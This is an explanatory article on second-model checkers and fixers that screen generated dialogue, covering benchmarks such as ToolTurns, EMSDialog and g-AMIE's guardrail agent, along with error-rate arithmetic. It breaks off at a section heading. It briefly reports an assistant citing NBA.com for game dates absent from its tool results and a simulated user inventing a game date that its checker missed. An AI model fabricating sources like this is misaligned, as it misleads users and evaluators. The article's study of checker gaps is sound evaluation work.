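# Using a second language model to edit or redact generated dialogue

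## What a second-model editor is and where it is used

A second-model editor is a step that checks a language model's dialogue before it reaches a person, program or dataset. One model call writes a line, and another compares it with a set of rules and passes or blocks it. In many systems, a further call repairs the line. Developers use this step when generating synthetic conversations for training, in chat services, and in tests where one model plays a customer or patient so that researchers can examine another model.

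The generator is the model that writes the dialogue, and a draft is its text before any check or edit. The checker is the model call that looks for faults in a draft; it is also called a "critic", "verifier", "filter" or "guardrail" in the literature. The fixer is the model call that rewrites a draft the checker has flagged. The editor is the checker and fixer together, whether they use one model or two. A turn is one speaker's message in a dialogue.

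### From draft to committed turn

Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) use a fairly simple version of the pipeline in *ToolTurns*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for assistants that look things up through online tools. A language model, the generator, plays the user. To write a user turn, it receives the conversation so far and a description of the tools. If the assistant has asked a clarifying question, the generator also receives a few facts that the pretend user has in mind. The message it returns is the draft.

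The checker receives that draft, the conversation and a list of eleven kinds of fault. It returns a violation report with a yes-or-no field for whether anything is wrong and a list of the faults by type. If the field is "no", the draft goes into the conversation unchanged. If it is "yes", the fixer receives the conversation, the draft and the report, with instructions to fix every listed fault, preserve the message's purpose and add no new faults. The fixer's text then replaces the draft as the next user turn.

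Only that final text enters the conversation history. The assistant never receives the draft, and at the next turn the generator receives the fixer's wording as its own earlier message. In this design, nothing checks the fixer's text before it enters the history, so the fixer's mistakes stay there, as do any the checker missed.

*From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) closes that gap with a loop of checks and revisions. Its benchmark tests assistants that search hospital records, again with a model playing the user. When the checker rejects a draft, another model call produces a revision and an explanation of the fault. The checker then reviews the revision, and this repeats until a version passes. Another checker reviews the whole finished dialogue. If it finds that the simulated user broke its instructions, the program discards the dialogue and runs it again,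 with the explanation added to the prompts as a past mistake to avoid.

A checker can judge dialogue only against the information it is given. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, a benchmark for programming assistants, King and Flanigan (2026) give the checker the full text of the software problem that the simulated user is supposed to have. The checker can then tell whether an error message was copied from that text or made up by the generator.

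The "second model" can be the same model called again with a different prompt. Gholami and colleagues use a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 for generating, checking and fixing, and King and Flanigan do the same with Llama 3.3 70B. Lee and colleagues use different models, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the simulated user and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash as the whole-dialogue checker. They also set randomness high for the simulated user so that its wording varies, and to zero for the checkers so that their verdicts are consistent.

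### One draft, four outcomes

In an invented example, a simulated traveller wants to get to York. The assistant says that several trains run this afternoon and asks whether the traveller would like a direct one. The generator then drafts the traveller's next turn: "Direct, please. You said the 14:10 is £32, so book me on that." The assistant had not mentioned a 14:10 train or a price.

| Action | What enters the history |
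|---|---|
| Acceptance | The draft, word for word |
| Rejection | Nothing; the program asks for a new draft or ends the dialogue |
| Redaction | "Direct, please. Book me on that." |
| Rewrite | "Direct, please. Which trains are there, and what do they cost? I'd like to book one." |

Acceptance is the wrong choice here. The assistant must now contradict its customer or play along with a train that may not exist.

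Rejecting the draft removes both the invented price and the one useful word, "direct". Unless the program passes the reason for the rejection to the generator, a new draft may well repeat the fault, because the generator works from the same history and instructions.

Redaction removes, masks or generalises part of a draft and leaves the rest unchanged. In the table, it removed the false claim but left "that" with nothing to refer to. Generalising the claim to "you said there are trains this afternoon", which is true, would have worked better.

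The rewrite reads best, but a fixer that writes new wording can also make collateral changes, which are changes the fault did not require. For example, if it had written "book me on the cheapest one", it would have given the traveller a preference for low fares that nobody specified.

### Where the pattern came from

The techniques behind second-model editing predate the current benchmarks. In Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2022), a model criticised its own answer against a written principle and revised it, and the revised answers became training data. The new element was using a written principle as the critic's standard. Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) dropped the training and had one model draft, comment and redraft in a loop at the time of use. *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models* (Jandaghi, Sheng et al., 2024) applied the idea to whole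 conversations between invented characters, using several critic models to choose the best conversations for improving the generator. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen et al., 2024) trained a separate small model to correct answers, which works even when the builder cannot access the generator's internals. The results from this work don't show how much an editor adds today because the models tested are too old. *Aligner*, for instance, was tested on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2.

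### Misses and false alarms

A checker can miss a faulty draft by passing it (a false negative) or raise a false alarm by flagging a sound one (a false positive). Misses lower recall, which is the share of faulty drafts that the checker flags, and false alarms lower precision, which is the share of flagged drafts that are faulty.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty, and the checker flags 120, of which 80 are actually faulty. The checker has missed 20 faulty drafts and raised 40 false alarms. Its recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and its precision is 80 out of 120, or 67%.

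If the generator improves until only 20 drafts in 1,000 are faulty and the checker stays the same, the checker still catches 80% of the faulty drafts (16) and still flags about 4.4% of the sound ones (44). Precision drops to about 27% because there are fewer faults to find among roughly the same number of sound drafts. As the generator improves, a larger share of the editor's work goes into text that needed no editing. King and Flanigan's checker prompt includes the warning that violations are not the norm and that a reply is not a violation just because it could be better.

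A checker flags some sound drafts and misses some faulty ones, so the share it flags is not the share that are faulty. Someone has to read the drafts to find these errors.

### What a miss costs in each use

In synthetic training dialogue, a missed fault becomes an example to imitate. A model trained on the York traveller's lines learns to quote offers nobody made, and one trained on the assistant's lines may learn to honour them. One bad line among thousands probably does little. A kind of fault that the checker misses every time is more dangerous, because it will recur throughout the dataset and nobody is going to read twenty thousand conversations to find it. A single false alarm does little harm by comparison, since the builder can generate another dialogue and no one is waiting for it.

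Live chat reverses several of these conditions. The generator writes the assistant's side, and a person may act on an error the editor misses before anyone notices it. That is why g-AMIE, a medical interviewer with guardrails, checks its messages for individual medical advice before the patient reads them. False alarms also make the conversation worse, because the person gets a refusal or a blander answer instead of a good one. The builder can't rerun a whole bad conversation either, because the person has already had it.

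When the speaker is a simulated user in a test, an error the checker misses distorts the measurement. Gholami and colleagues report a case in which the assistant under test, GPT-4o-mini, could not find the date of the Los Angeles Lakers' first home game in October. The simulated user then claimed to have looked it up on the team's website and said it was October 28, against the Sacramento Kings. Neither the date nor the opponent appears earlier in the dialogue. The checker passed the turn, so the remaining requests were about the invented game. The LLM judge (a language model that scores results) still marked the opening request as failed, because the assistant itself had never answered it.

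Lee and colleagues manually reviewed their whole-dialogue checker's decisions on 100 dialogues and found that it had wrongly rejected 10% and wrongly accepted 9%. The wrong rejections only required a rerun. Most of the wrong acceptances were lapses of conduct, such as a user who ended the conversation without a last double-check, and the team judged that none of them spoiled the task. These errors are tolerable in a test, but the same 9% might not be in a medical chat. The percentages appear to be shares of all 100 dialogues, so calculating recall or precision would also require the number of dialogues in which the user really went wrong.

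### Why builders add a call

Builders who add an editor have generally already put the rules in the generator's instructions. The prompt for King and Flanigan's simulated user contains 24 numbered rules, including that the user has no terminal and must not pretend to run code, but the drafts still broke the rules. Human annotators who checked sampled dialogues found that the simulated user kept within the limits of its situation in 92.2% of turns without the editor and 99.7% with it. The share of dialogues with no faults of any kind rose from 82.5% to 97.5%.

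This is a large gain for a model that checks itself against rules it already had. A plausible but untested reason is that the generator has to stay in character, be brief, answer the question and obey two dozen rules all at once, while the checker only has to check a finished sentence. The comparison is between the simulator with and without revision, so it doesn't show whether a stronger generator would have closed the gap alone.

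The other alternative is to retrain the generator, but often the builder rents the model through an interface and can't access its weights. Retraining also takes more resources than training a corrector, and how much more depends on the generator's size. Ji and colleagues estimate that for a 70-billion-parameter generator, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model towards preferred answers, takes 22.5 times the training resources of their 7-billion-parameter corrector. For a 7-billion-parameter generator it takes 2.25 times as much, and direct preference optimisation, a leaner method, takes 1.125 times as much. These figures exclude the computing needed to run the corrector on every answer. A checker that works from a prompt needs no training, and its builder can change a rule by editing a sentence.

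A second-model editor adds model calls to every turn. In the ToolTurns pipeline, a draft that passes takes two calls and a flagged one takes three, so if the checker flags a share *p* of drafts, the average is 2 + *p* calls per turn. When Gholami and colleagues ran their editor over 1,272 unrevised drafts, it flagged 42.7%. At that rate, the average is about 2.4 calls per turn, compared with one for the generator alone. In the loop that Lee and colleagues use, each extra round of revision and checking adds two more calls.

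The calls also have to run one after another, because the checker needs a written message to judge. If each takes two seconds, a flagged reply that needs three calls arrives after six. That delay is acceptable when producing training data overnight, but in live chat the user has to wait, and the builder cannot show the reply word by word as the generator writes it without also showing the faults. Each call also rereads the conversation, so the computation grows with the length of the dialogue. Ji and colleagues similarly object that critique-and-revise prompting in general takes several rounds and fills up the limited amount of text a model can read at once.

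Some faults can be caught without calling a model. Gholami and colleagues use fixed rules in code to catch word-for-word repetition and empty messages, and King and Flanigan do the same for replies over the length limit.

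## Which faults the checker looks for and how it finds them

The faults a checker should look for depend on the dialogue's purpose. A simulated customer has to keep to the facts of the test, while a medical chatbot has to leave out anything that only a clinician may tell a patient. Most faults builders target fall into six groups: broken form, dialogue faults, character faults, unsupported facts, private details and forbidden content.

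### Six groups of fault

A draft has broken form when it is wrong as a message, whatever its content. Chat models read a conversation as one text in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) used those markers to make one small model, Llama 3 8B, write both sides of practice conversations for training empathetic assistants. They put the marker for a user's turn at the end of the conversation so far, and the model continued as the user. With this method, a marker left inside a message or an assistant's line under the user's name would be broken form.

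In ToolTurns, the assistant should return each final answer through a special function call, but GPT-OSS-120B wrote at least one answer as ordinary text in 56.1% of its dialogues. The program treated the text as a message to the user, so the simulated user kept replying. In one dialogue, the simulated user asked about festival food while its question about a game's start time was still officially open.

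In a dialogue fault, the message is well formed but fits the conversation badly. It may repeat an earlier request, ignore what the other speaker wrote or fail to advance the task. In some ToolTurns drafts, the user asked for information that the assistant had just supplied or declined to give. Shayegani and colleagues found that their simulated users sometimes drifted to a new topic. Real people also do this, as the researchers note, but the real conversations they wanted to match mostly stayed on one subject. They addressed the drift with a short instruction to the generator, because longer instructions lowered dialogue quality and extra example conversations made drift more likely. Their generator, Llama 3 8B, is a small model from 2024, so a current model may handle long instructions better.

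Character faults are lines that don't suit the speaker. King and Flanigan's simulated programmer has no terminal, so a line claiming to have run code contradicts the role. Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious kind in *EMSDialog*. They turned real ambulance reports into 4,414 synthetic conversations between crews, patients and bystanders. Some early drafts stated behaviour without showing it. The dialogue called a patient "combative" instead of having him shout or resist. A medic declared a patient "oriented to place" without asking "Where are we?" These drafts agree with the ambulance reports, so a fact check alone would pass them.

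*CATCH* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports another character fault in generated counselling sessions. The generator's prompt contained the theory of single-session therapy, which treats each meeting as complete in itself, and jargon from the theory appeared in the dialogue.

Unsupported facts are claims with no basis in the conversation or the source material. If an ambulance report doesn't mention diabetes, the patient in the dialogue shouldn't have it. Ge and colleagues also count omissions as faults, so a dialogue that leaves out a recorded symptom fails.

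Private details matter most when the generator works from real people's words or records. Ge and colleagues started from de-identified reports, which removes most of the problem before the checker runs. Chen and colleagues built their clients from posts about mental health on the Chinese website Yixinli. Their filtering stage covers structure, focus and jargon, so any identifying details have to be removed elsewhere. A simple rule can find a phone number or an email address by its format, but a description of a client as the only dentist in a named village is much harder to catch because no single word in it is private.

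Forbidden content is anything the speaker must not say, even when it is true and in character. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, set such a rule for g-AMIE, Google's medical interviewer. g-AMIE may ask about symptoms but may not offer a diagnosis, even a correct one, or recommend treatment, because a doctor does that later.

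### The eleven types in ToolTurns

Gholami and colleagues give their checker this list of violation types:

| Type | What the checker flags |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Making an earlier request again, or repeating information already in the conversation |
| Hallucination | Inventing a fact and attributing it to the assistant or its tools |
| Contextual unawareness | Ignoring what the assistant wrote, or asking for something it has already provided |
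| Verbosity | Needless length |
| Conversational flow | Phrasing that is unnatural or disconnected from the exchange |
| False agreement | Claiming to have received information that never came |
| Excessive restatement | Echoing the assistant's reply where a brief acknowledgement would do |
| Lack of progress | Leaving the assistant's question unanswered, or getting the task no further |
| Vagueness | A request too general to act on |
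| Ignoring assistant questions | Not addressing a direct question |
| Templating | Reusing an earlier sentence almost word for word, with only the key term changed |

Hallucination and false agreement concern unsupported facts, and the other nine types concern how the message fits the conversation. The list doesn't cover private or dangerous content, which is reasonable for a simulated user who asks about phones and basketball. Some types overlap, so the number of violations can exceed the number of faulty drafts. For example, a user who doesn't answer the assistant's question commits both "lack of progress" and "ignoring assistant questions".

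The definition of hallucination also leaves a gap, because it covers only facts that the user attributes to the assistant or its tools. The simulated user attributed the invented Lakers date to the team's website, which may be why the checker passed it. The generator's instructions have a similar gap, because they let the user supply new details, such as a location or a budget, as a real user would. A better rule would let simulated users make up facts about themselves but not about the world.

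### What the checker can compare the draft with

The ToolTurns checker works from the conversation as the user sees it, without the assistant's tool calls or their results. In one dialogue, GPT-OSS-120B listed three Lakers home games in October 2026 and cited NBA.com, although none of the dates appeared in any tool result. The simulated user then asked when the October 25 game would start. The question is reasonable, since a real fan would have believed the assistant too. The fault is in the assistant's turn, and the benchmark has to leave that turn unchanged because it measures the assistant.

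Ge and colleagues also give their checkers the ambulance report, much as King and Flanigan give theirs the full software problem.

Chen and colleagues' framework makes narrower comparisons. It attaches a written rationale to each of the counsellor's replies, covering what the counsellor remembers about the client, where the session should go next and how to phrase the reply. A checking agent compares the remembered details with a label for the current stage of therapy, the plan for the session with the labels for this stage and the earlier ones, and the phrasing strategy with the plan and the actual reply. Each check involves only a few short texts, and a model can probably find a contradiction between them more easily than a general lack of quality.

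### Definitions, examples and reports

The checker also needs a written description of what counts as a fault. With only an instruction such as "flag unrealistic dialogue", the model's standard of realism could change from one draft to the next. For EMSDialog, an expert in emergency medicine wrote a rubric describing how ambulance crews typically talk. The style checker's prompt contains this rubric and examples of realistic emergency dialogue.

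A violation report is more useful to the fixer when it identifies the specific fault. A report that the dialogue omits the patient's penicillin allergy makes the fixer's task much clearer than a report that the dialogue is incomplete. In EMSDialog, the style checker returns either a pass or a list of criticisms with suggested changes, and the factual checker lists the exact medical terms that are missing or invented.

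A prompt can also require a model to write out its arguments before its verdict. Vedadi and colleagues did this with the automatic rater they built to score g-AMIE's work. The rater lists arguments for and against a finding, each with a topic, an explanation and a note of its importance, and then gives its verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. A language model writes one word after another, so its verdict can draw on the written arguments only if they come first.

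### Rules in code

Some of these comparisons don't need a model's opinion at all. The factual checker in EMSDialog runs the same fixed procedure each time:

1. A medical text tool extracts the clinical terms from the ambulance report and from the dialogue.
2. The program pairs any terms that are identical.
3. A medical language model, GatorTron, converts each remaining term into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program pairs two terms if their embeddings are similar enough.
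4. Any unpaired term from the report counts as missing, and any unpaired term from the dialogue counts as hallucinated.

Step 3 measures cosine similarity, which for two embeddings *a* and *b* is *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|). This multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results and divides by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Ge and colleagues pair two terms at 0.8 or above. A higher threshold would make the checker flag more harmless rewordings, such as "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction", while a lower one would make it accept more terms that are related but wrong.

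Even at 0.8, some errors could get through. "Left arm pain" and "right arm pain" differ by one word and may well count as a match. The method also compares lists of terms without recording whom each term describes. If the report says the patient takes aspirin and the dialogue says her husband takes it, both lists contain "aspirin" and the checker finds no error. Any term the extraction tool doesn't recognise is absent from both lists, so the checker can't flag it.

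A separate rule checks the order of topics. Ge and colleagues used official emergency-medicine guidelines to list which topics may follow each topic. The program checks every pair of neighbouring lines and reports an error if the second line's topic isn't allowed to follow the first's, or if a topic doesn't exist in the scheme. The correct order depends on the patient's condition. For example, a score of 8 or less on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness, means that the patient is in a coma, so the crew must check airway, breathing and circulation before anyone takes a medical history. Because the program looks at only two lines at a time, a conversation that circles between permitted topics would pass this test.

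Rules can also select drafts for a model to check. Chen and colleagues use a keyword list to find statements with too many specialist terms, then pass the matches to DeepSeek-R1, which judges whether the language is too technical. This reduces the number of model calls, but a statement whose jargon isn't on the list never reaches the model.

ToolTurns instead runs its coded rules alongside the model. The rules flag exact repetition, empty messages, and near-duplicate sentence frames, such as "Can you show me hotels in Rome?" followed by "Can you show me flights in Rome?" The model also looks for templating, so the two methods partly overlap.

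### Trained classifiers, votes and thresholds

A builder with enough labelled examples can train a classifier for a particular quality. Shayegani and colleagues trained several scoring models for empathy and also used GPT-4o as an LLM judge. Each trained scorer combines an existing language model, which stays fixed during training, with a small network that learns to convert the model's internal representation of a conversation into a score.

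The training data includes human ratings of 672 real conversations with AI assistants. GPT-4o also wrote a more empathetic and a less empathetic version of the assistant's side. One part of the training penalises the scorer by the square of the difference between its predicted score and the human rating. If a person gave 0.8 and the scorer predicts 0.5, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. Two other parts penalise the scorer if it doesn't score the more empathetic version above the original and the original above the less empathetic version. Because of these two parts, the scores partly reflect GPT-4o's way of sounding empathetic, which may not be what users want.

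Shayegani and colleagues use the scores to measure and improve assistants, not to block messages. To use such a scorer as a checker, a builder would have to choose the score below which a draft fails.

Another option is to ask for several verdicts and take the majority. Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to judge whether each counselling dialogue followed the structure of the therapy and stayed on its goal, and kept only those that passed a majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), but if they always make the same mistakes, it is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. Repeated calls to one model probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

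### g-AMIE's guardrail agent

g-AMIE combines a written definition, labelled examples and a checker that can also revise. The system interviews a patient by text chat, then writes a case summary and a draft message to the patient. A doctor reviews both and decides what the patient will hear. Until then, g-AMIE must not give individual medical advice. Vedadi and colleagues define this as a diagnosis for the particular patient or a recommendation for managing their condition, such as a medicine, a test, a referral or a change in lifestyle.

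The generator's job makes this rule hard to follow. It first takes a general history, then lists possible diagnoses and generates questions to narrow the list. Its prompt includes the current list, which is the information it has to withhold. At the end it invites questions, and a worried patient is likely to ask what is wrong. The generator is instructed not to answer such questions, but Vedadi and colleagues judged that instructions alone were not enough, since a model trained to be helpful may answer anyway.

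A guardrail agent screens every reply before the patient sees it. If it detects individual advice, it revises the reply, making up to three attempts per turn to keep the delay acceptable. Vedadi and colleagues describe no fallback for a reply that still contains advice after the third attempt. The guardrail agent and the generator both run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer Google models have since replaced.

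#### Testing the classifier

To test whether Gemini could recognise medical advice, Vedadi and colleagues used 100 conversations between an earlier version of the system and actors playing patients. Three medical students rated all 1,309 turns on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely" individual advice. At first they agreed 80% of the time. The two students who agreed most with each other did so more than 90% of the time, and the team averaged their ratings to produce the final labels.

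The guardrail agent's prompt contains the definition and eleven examples from this set, six without advice and five with it. On the rest of the set, the classifier reached 95.96% accuracy. This is a good result for such an ambiguous task, but there are several reasons to think it flatters the classifier:

- Leaving out the student who disagreed most probably removed some of the hardest judgements from the labels.
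- The team used the same conversations to tune the prompt and to measure its accuracy, so the prompt may suit them better than it would suit new ones.
- The test set may have left out difficult turns. No whole number of correct answers out of the remaining 1,298 turns gives 95.96%, so the team probably excluded some, perhaps those with the rating "unclear".
- The earlier system was free to give advice and often had no reason to disguise it. In g-AMIE, the guardrail agent sees drafts from a generator that is already trying to avoid advice, so the remaining faults are likely to be subtler.

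The accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error. Vedadi and colleagues don't report how much of the advice the classifier missed or how often it flagged a harmless reply.

#### Consultations with patient actors

The main study used 60 medical scenarios. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care doctor and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice. The actors had instructions to raise concerns and ask questions, including about their diagnosis. Independent doctors then read the consultations and judged whether they contained individual advice.

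| Interviewer | Consultations without advice | Consultations that definitely contained advice |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 90.0% | 0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% | 5% |
| Primary care doctors | 71.7% | 15% |

In the first column, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants are ahead of g-AMIE by one consultation, 55 to 54 out of 60. In the second column, which uses a stricter threshold, g-AMIE is ahead by three. The order of the top two therefore depends on how certain the rater has to be before a remark counts as advice.

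Some of g-AMIE's remarks were hard to classify as advice or not. After a patient gave a blood pressure reading, g-AMIE suggested that a more detailed log of readings would be helpful, which could be either part of taking a history or a recommendation to monitor blood pressure at home. Only one doctor rated each consultation for advice, so a different rater might have classified some cases differently. Other cases were clear. When a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss specific possibilities. One of the doctors broke the rule by telling a pregnant patient that he would order blood work because her epilepsy medicine needed adjusting.

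Doctors normally give advice as part of a consultation, and nobody had trained these doctors to hold it back, so their lower score doesn't show that they are careless. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the comparison to judge how clinicians would behave in real practice.

The guardrail also doesn't seem to have stopped g-AMIE from conducting a useful interview. g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning signs listed for each scenario, more than either group of clinicians did, and the actors preferred talking to it. However, a version without the guardrail might have done better.

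Vedadi and colleagues also had an automatic rater score the consultations for advice. Its scores favoured g-AMIE more strongly than the human ratings did. The rater ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model as the generator and the guardrail agent, so it may have overlooked the same faults. When it used a checklist to score coverage of warning signs, its results were similar to the human ratings. This suggests the rater is more reliable with a concrete list than with an ambiguous idea like "individual advice".

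The study did not test g-AMIE without its guardrail agent, so the 90.0% measures the whole system. Some or even most of the restraint may come from the instructions to the generator. Running the system with the guardrail switched off, or counting the replies it changed, would show how much the guardrail adds.

### From error rates to faulty conversations

A single accuracy figure can hide very different checkers. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 turns are faulty, which makes 50 faulty turns and 950 sound ones. A checker with 90% recall catches 45 of the faults and misses 5. If it also raises false alarms on 4% of the sound turns, it flags 38 of them. It is right about 45 faulty turns and 912 sound ones, so its accuracy is 95.7%, close to the figure for g-AMIE's classifier. Another checker can reach the same accuracy while missing six times as many faults:

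| | Cautious checker | Lenient checker | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| Faults missed | 5 | 30 | 50 |
| Sound turns flagged | 38 | 13 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.0% |

Passing every turn unchecked would be 95.0% accurate here, because most turns are sound. The cautious checker is the better choice for a medical chat, even though almost half the turns it flags are sound. The lenient checker might suit a service where needless refusals annoy people more than occasional faults do.

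Errors also accumulate over a conversation. Suppose that each turn has a 2% chance of being faulty and the checker has 80% recall. The chance that a turn contains a fault and the checker misses it is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%. The chance that a 20-turn conversation contains at least one such fault is

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰ ≈ 7.7%.

The checker reduces the share of conversations that contain a fault from about one in three to about one in 13. To reduce it to one in 100, the checker would need a recall of about 97.5%.

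The same calculation can also convert a rate per consultation into a rate per reply. If g-AMIE's consultations had 20 replies each, and 10% of consultations contained some advice, only about one reply in 190 would contain advice. The consultations may have been longer or shorter, but even a low fault rate per reply can produce a noticeable rate per consultation.

These figures assume that faults occur independently and that the fixer adds no new ones. Faults may well cluster, because a simulated user who invents a basketball game in one turn is likely to ask about it in the next. Clustering would put the same number of faults into fewer conversations.

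False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. If the checker in this example also flags 4% of turns that have no fault, it will send at least one such turn for editing in about 55% of 20-turn conversations.

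## Rejecting a draft and redacting part of it

Rejecting a flagged draft adds no wording, so it can't introduce new errors. But it discards good drafts when the checker flags them by mistake, and it can change what kinds of dialogue remain.

### Four ways to reject

The most drastic option is to discard the whole dialogue, which makes sense when later turns depend on the fault. If a simulated traveller invents a 14:10 train and the assistant then books it, removing the traveller's line leaves a booking for a train that nobody mentioned.

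This option also favours short dialogues, because every extra turn is another chance for a false alarm. At the earlier rate of 4% per faultless turn, if a program started with equal numbers of faultless 10-turn and 20-turn dialogues, only 40% of the dialogues it kept would have 20 turns.

Regenerating a single turn keeps the earlier turns, but the new draft may repeat the same fault. To avoid this, when their checking agent rejects part of a counsellor's written rationale, Chen and colleagues raise the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. They also add a label to the prompt to steer the model towards an acceptable version. The higher temperature makes a different draft more likely, but it also makes a strange one more likely. The loop stops when a version passes or after a maximum number of attempts.

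The program can also ask for several drafts at the start and keep the best. This always selects a draft, even when all of them are poor, so builders usually need a pass-or-fail check as well. Comparing drafts in pairs avoids the need to set a quality threshold for choosing the best one, but the number of comparisons grows quickly as drafts are added. Five drafts make ten pairs, and judging each pair separately on five qualities takes 50 model calls.

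In live chat, rejection means blocking the reply. The person sees a refusal, a stock message or a delay while the generator tries again.

### Choosing conversations for Synthetic-Persona-Chat

Jandaghi and colleagues combined pass-or-fail checks with a contest between drafts to build Synthetic-Persona-Chat, a set of 20,000 conversations between invented characters. Each character has a profile of five short statements, such as "I am a vegan." For each pair of characters, a 24-billion-parameter model writes several draft conversations, using five existing conversations as examples. The critics that judge these drafts are prompts to the same model.

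Two of the critics remove toxic and unfaithful conversations. A conversation *D* is faithful if, for every statement *π* in either profile,

P(*π* | *D*) ≥ P(*π*).

The conversation must not make any statement in the profiles less likely to be true. To test this, the program asks the model whether the conversation contradicts the profiles, and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" with and without the conversation in the prompt. If including the conversation makes "Yes" more likely or "No" less likely, the program drops it.

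Other critics then compare the surviving candidates in pairs for qualities such as depth, coherence and likeability, and a majority vote selects one winner. Jandaghi and colleagues tested five of these critics on conversations that people had already rated. The critics' rankings agreed with the human ratings on 84% of pairs for depth, the lowest figure, and 96% for coherence, the highest. The winning conversations become examples for the next round of generation, and the published dataset went through three rounds.

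The researchers tested the result by showing people a synthetic conversation next to one from Persona-Chat, an older dataset written by crowd workers, and asking which was synthetic. People correctly identified the synthetic one in 17.2% of pairs after the first round, 18.5% after the second and 8.8% after the third. Most of the remaining third-round results were ties, but in 35.2% of all third-round pairs people mistook the human-written conversation for the synthetic one.

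The drop to 8.8% is encouraging but tentative. Persona-Chat is easy to beat because its crowd workers tended to copy words straight from their profiles. Agreement between the raters was also weak in the third round. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.22, down from 0.41 in the first round.

Faithfulness did not improve over the rounds. Human readers chose the profile statements they could infer from each conversation, and 78.5%, 80.5% and 76.6% of their choices in successive rounds belonged to the speakers. When Jandaghi and colleagues ran the first round without the faithfulness critic, the figure was only 66.1%. Selection seems to have helped clearly in the first round, but later rounds did not add to that gain. The critics may have limited further improvement, since they used the same model as the generator and did not improve between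 rounds.

The definition of faithfulness also has a large gap. In one example from the critic's prompt, a speaker claims several facts from the other character's profile, including a twin brother and prizes for tap dancing. The prompt labels this conversation faithful because nothing in the speaker's own profile contradicts them. In a sample from the finished dataset, a character whose profile says "I am unsociable" arranges to go skiing with a new acquaintance that weekend.

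Jandaghi and colleagues also removed the few conversations that an outside tool rated strongly toxic. They print an extract from one of these, in which a restaurant worker complains that the boss is "a real jerk". If the rest of the conversation was equally mild, the tool was wrong to rate it strongly toxic.

Selecting dialogues for their quality has another drawback, which the researchers acknowledge. Both speakers in the dataset are always fluent, and their conversations flow without interruptions or lost connections. A chatbot trained only on such conversations would have little practice with a distracted person who answers only half of a question.

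### Voting on counselling sessions

Chen and colleagues reject sessions without ranking them. GPT-4o writes each session in three stages: identifying a goal, working towards it and ending the session. Each stage builds on the previous one, so a badly chosen goal affects everything that follows, which is a good reason to vote on the whole session. The program also drops sessions with abnormal turns or disordered statements. If a statement has too much jargon, the program revises it instead of dropping the session.

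The finished dataset contains 233 sessions with 6,898 counsellor replies. Chen and colleagues don't report how many sessions the vote rejected, and they didn't train a model on unfiltered sessions for comparison.

The results from the trained models can't settle this either. After training, Qwen3-8B's score for keeping a session directed at a goal rose from 2.85 to 4.30, but its score for interpersonal effectiveness fell from 5.43 to 5.10. The vote covered only structure and goals, so a well-organised but cold session could pass. That could explain both changes, but so could the staged writing and the rationales in the training data.

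### How many faults remain

A builder can estimate how many faults survive a filter from three numbers. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are faulty, *r* the checker's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of sound drafts that it flags. Of all the drafts:

- *p*(1 − *r*) are faulty and pass the checker.
- (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) are sound and pass the checker.

These two groups make up everything the program keeps, so the share of kept drafts that are faulty is

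*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose that 10% of drafts are faulty (*p* = 0.10), and that the program rejects 90% of the faulty drafts (*r* = 0.90) and 5% of the sound ones (*f* = 0.05). The faulty drafts that pass are 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 of the total, and the sound ones are 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The program keeps 86.5% of drafts, of which about 1.2% are faulty, and a third of the drafts it rejects are sound. To get 20,000 dialogues, the builder has to generate about 23,100, and about 230 of those kept are still faulty.

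Changing one number at a time shows how much each matters:

| Case | Drafts kept | Faulty share of kept drafts |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.10, *r* = 0.90, *f* = 0.05 | 86.5% | 1.2% |
| More faulty drafts (*p* = 0.30) | 69.5% | 4.3% |
| Lower recall (*r* = 0.50) | 90.5% | 5.5% |
| More false alarms (*f* = 0.20) | 73.0% | 1.4% |

When generating more drafts takes little compute, a builder should therefore usually accept a stricter checker, even if it raises more false alarms. The share of drafts kept is a poor guide to quality on its own, since the case with the lowest recall has both the most kept drafts and the most faults.

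As with majority votes, a second check helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. If two checkers with the error rates in the first row make their mistakes independently, the faulty share drops to about 0.12%. The formula counts only the faults on the checker's list, so it doesn't cover hidden traits of the generator that survive rejection.

The same formula applies to regenerating a turn if each attempt is independent, but a single average for *p* can mislead because some turns are much harder than others. Suppose a patient asks a medical chatbot whether a lump is cancer, and the generator gives forbidden advice in 80% of its drafts. With the same checker, only 27% of drafts pass, and about 30% of those contain forbidden advice. The checker rejects three drafts in a row 39% of the time. Retrying until a draft passes is therefore riskiest on the turns where the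 generator most often goes wrong, and on those turns a fixed safe reply after a few rejections is a better choice.

### How rejection changes the mix

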